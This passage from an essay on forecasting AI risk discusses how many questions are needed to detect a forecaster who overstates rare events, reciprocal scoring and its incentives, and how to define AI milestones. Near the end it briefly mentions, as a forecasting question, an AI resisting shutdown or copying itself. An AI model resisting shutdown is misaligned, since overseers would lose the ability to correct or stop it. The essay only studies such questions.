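These numbers are based on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from luck on questions where neither made a mistake. For instance, F might get a run of improbable outcomes on events with a 30% chance while G doesn't. In a tournament, people usually answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers and get identical scores on 99 questions out of 100, so that luck would cancel out.

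Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case. The calculation that follows is new, but it keeps their other assumptions.

Call G's minimum ε, which here is 0.01. On a question whose true probability p is below ε, F's expected advantage in logarithmic score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all questions, including those on which F and G agree, this comes to about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. To have a 95% chance of finishing ahead after N questions, F needs an average advantage of 1.645 standard deviations, so

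N = 1.645² × variance ÷ advantage²

The variance here is the variance of the difference between their scores on one question. If they answer different questions, it is 0.5, and N is about 2 billion. (Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate is lower because they wanted only a rough order of magnitude and left out constant factors.) If they answer the same questions, the difference is zero 99% of the time, and its variance is also about ε²/4, or 0.000025. N is then 1.645² × 40,000, or about 108,000.

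Most of those questions still don't help, because only the ones with a true probability below 1% can distinguish F from G. If every question had a true probability below 1%, F's advantage and the variance would both be 100 times larger, and N would fall to about 1,080.

| Questions | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 100,000,000 | About 1,000,000,000,000 |
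| The same for both | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |
| The same for both, all with true probabilities under 1% | About 1,100 | About 800 |

The new figures are approximate because the formula assumes that the total difference follows a bell curve. Only about five of the 1,100 rare events would happen, too few for the curve to fit well. Allowing for this raises the logarithmic figures to roughly 140,000 and 1,400.

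The bias is even easier to detect when the true probabilities are tiny. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If every 1% estimate had been right, the chance of that result would have been only about 5%. So we can detect a forecaster who habitually says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, and Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call the error undetectable.

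Nobody has used near-term questions to test whether the people who estimate AI risk exaggerate the probability of rare events. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions, and only some of them concerned unlikely events. Organisers would have to write hundreds of questions about separate rare events, such as particular dams failing or particular governments falling in a coup, and avoid groups of events with a common cause. Smaller risks would require many more questions, about 30,000 to catch someone who says one in 10,000 when the truth is far lower. A forecaster who passed would have shown that she doesn't exaggerate the risk of dam failures and coups, but she might still exaggerate the risk of an AI catastrophe.

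### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its distant questions, scores forecasts without using the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* that forecasters with good records be divided into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and her prize shrinks with the square of her error. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about 2100.

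The hope is that the most accurate answer will be what Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls a Schelling point, one that people choose without talking to each other because each expects the others to choose it. But they could also converge on a less accurate answer.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three people who must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three agree on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing hers. But if one of them always does the careful work, and the others know it, the others can win only by doing it too. The researchers therefore recommend recruiting people who care about their reputation for accuracy, and having outside judges reward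 good written arguments.

The scheme also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. If a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few others understand, using it will move her forecast further from the other group's median. Karger and colleagues' solution is to use large teams that share information. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

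Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in two studies. In one, they randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or to a control group. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. In the other, panels of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The researchers told them to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately and that nothing else changed. This avoids the problem that governments are more likely to act when an epidemic is already bad. The panels mostly agreed on which policies would save the most lives, and Karger and colleagues think the panels' recommendations still look sensible in hindsight.

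The COVID-19 study can't show that the method is accurate, though people sometimes cite it as proof, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy. The evidence on accuracy comes from the other study, whose questions had known answers. It shows that the incentive can replace ordinary scoring when good evidence is available to anyone who looks for it. Forecasts of AI catastrophe would need a stronger result, because more effort on that question may not bring people any closer to the truth.

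Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does. They add that the 2022 tournament's published medians now give forecasters a much easier way to predict each other. Suppose a superforecaster in a new tournament studies the evidence for a month and concludes that the risk of extinction is 3%. She knows the last group's median was 0.38% and expects the new one to be close to it. If the new median turns out to be 0.4%, she misses by 2.6 points if she reports 3%, but by only 0.02 points if she repeats the old figure. When many people reason this way, the new median will stay close to the old one regardless of the evidence, and observers may mistake the repetition for growing agreement.

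Organisers could reduce the problem by asking about outcomes that have no published estimates, but they can't make people forget the published estimates of extinction risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary scoring. They also argue that, because so many lives are at stake, better forecasts would be worthwhile even if they improved planning only one to five years ahead.

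### Forecasting milestones

Narayanan and Kapoor do think people can usefully predict when AI will reach certain milestones, such as a given score on a test or a given effect on the economy. These events are neither unique nor very rare, so if a forecaster has been right about several milestones, we have some reason to believe her about the next.

It is hard to decide what counts as reaching a milestone. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they believed this, they would want governments to make the safe arrival of such AI a global priority. But the question defined human intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the 96% on that definition, but thought it had little significance for policy. The superforecasters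 who rated questions for McCaslin and colleagues also seem to have thought the question mattered little, since they considered it worth 0.14% of an oracle.

Question writers can instead choose a more meaningful milestone and let people judge whether AI has reached it. In the adversarial collaboration, AI would count as "powerful" when more than 60% of a panel of economists agreed that it surpassed humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields. Forecasters then have to predict, in part, how economists will interpret those words. Even the question about copying and shutdown, which has detailed criteria, left room for dispute. One sceptic pointed out that an AI might have all three abilities "only barely", and expected people to improve their safeguards after a positive finding.

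Sceptics and worriers may also imagine different events when they read the same words. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A worried forecaster may picture an AI that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory incident that only technically meets the definition. They could then disagree about what the event would mean, even if they would agree about any particular case.

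Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to predict AI's effects on the world directly, such as changes in employment or military spending on AI, and researchers to measure how using AI changes people's work. Governments can use such forecasts without settling the argument about extinction, for example to prepare for large job losses. But these outcomes may be poor indicators of catastrophe. When the adversarial collaboration asked about faster US economic growth by 2030, the median participant on each side said it would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe at all.
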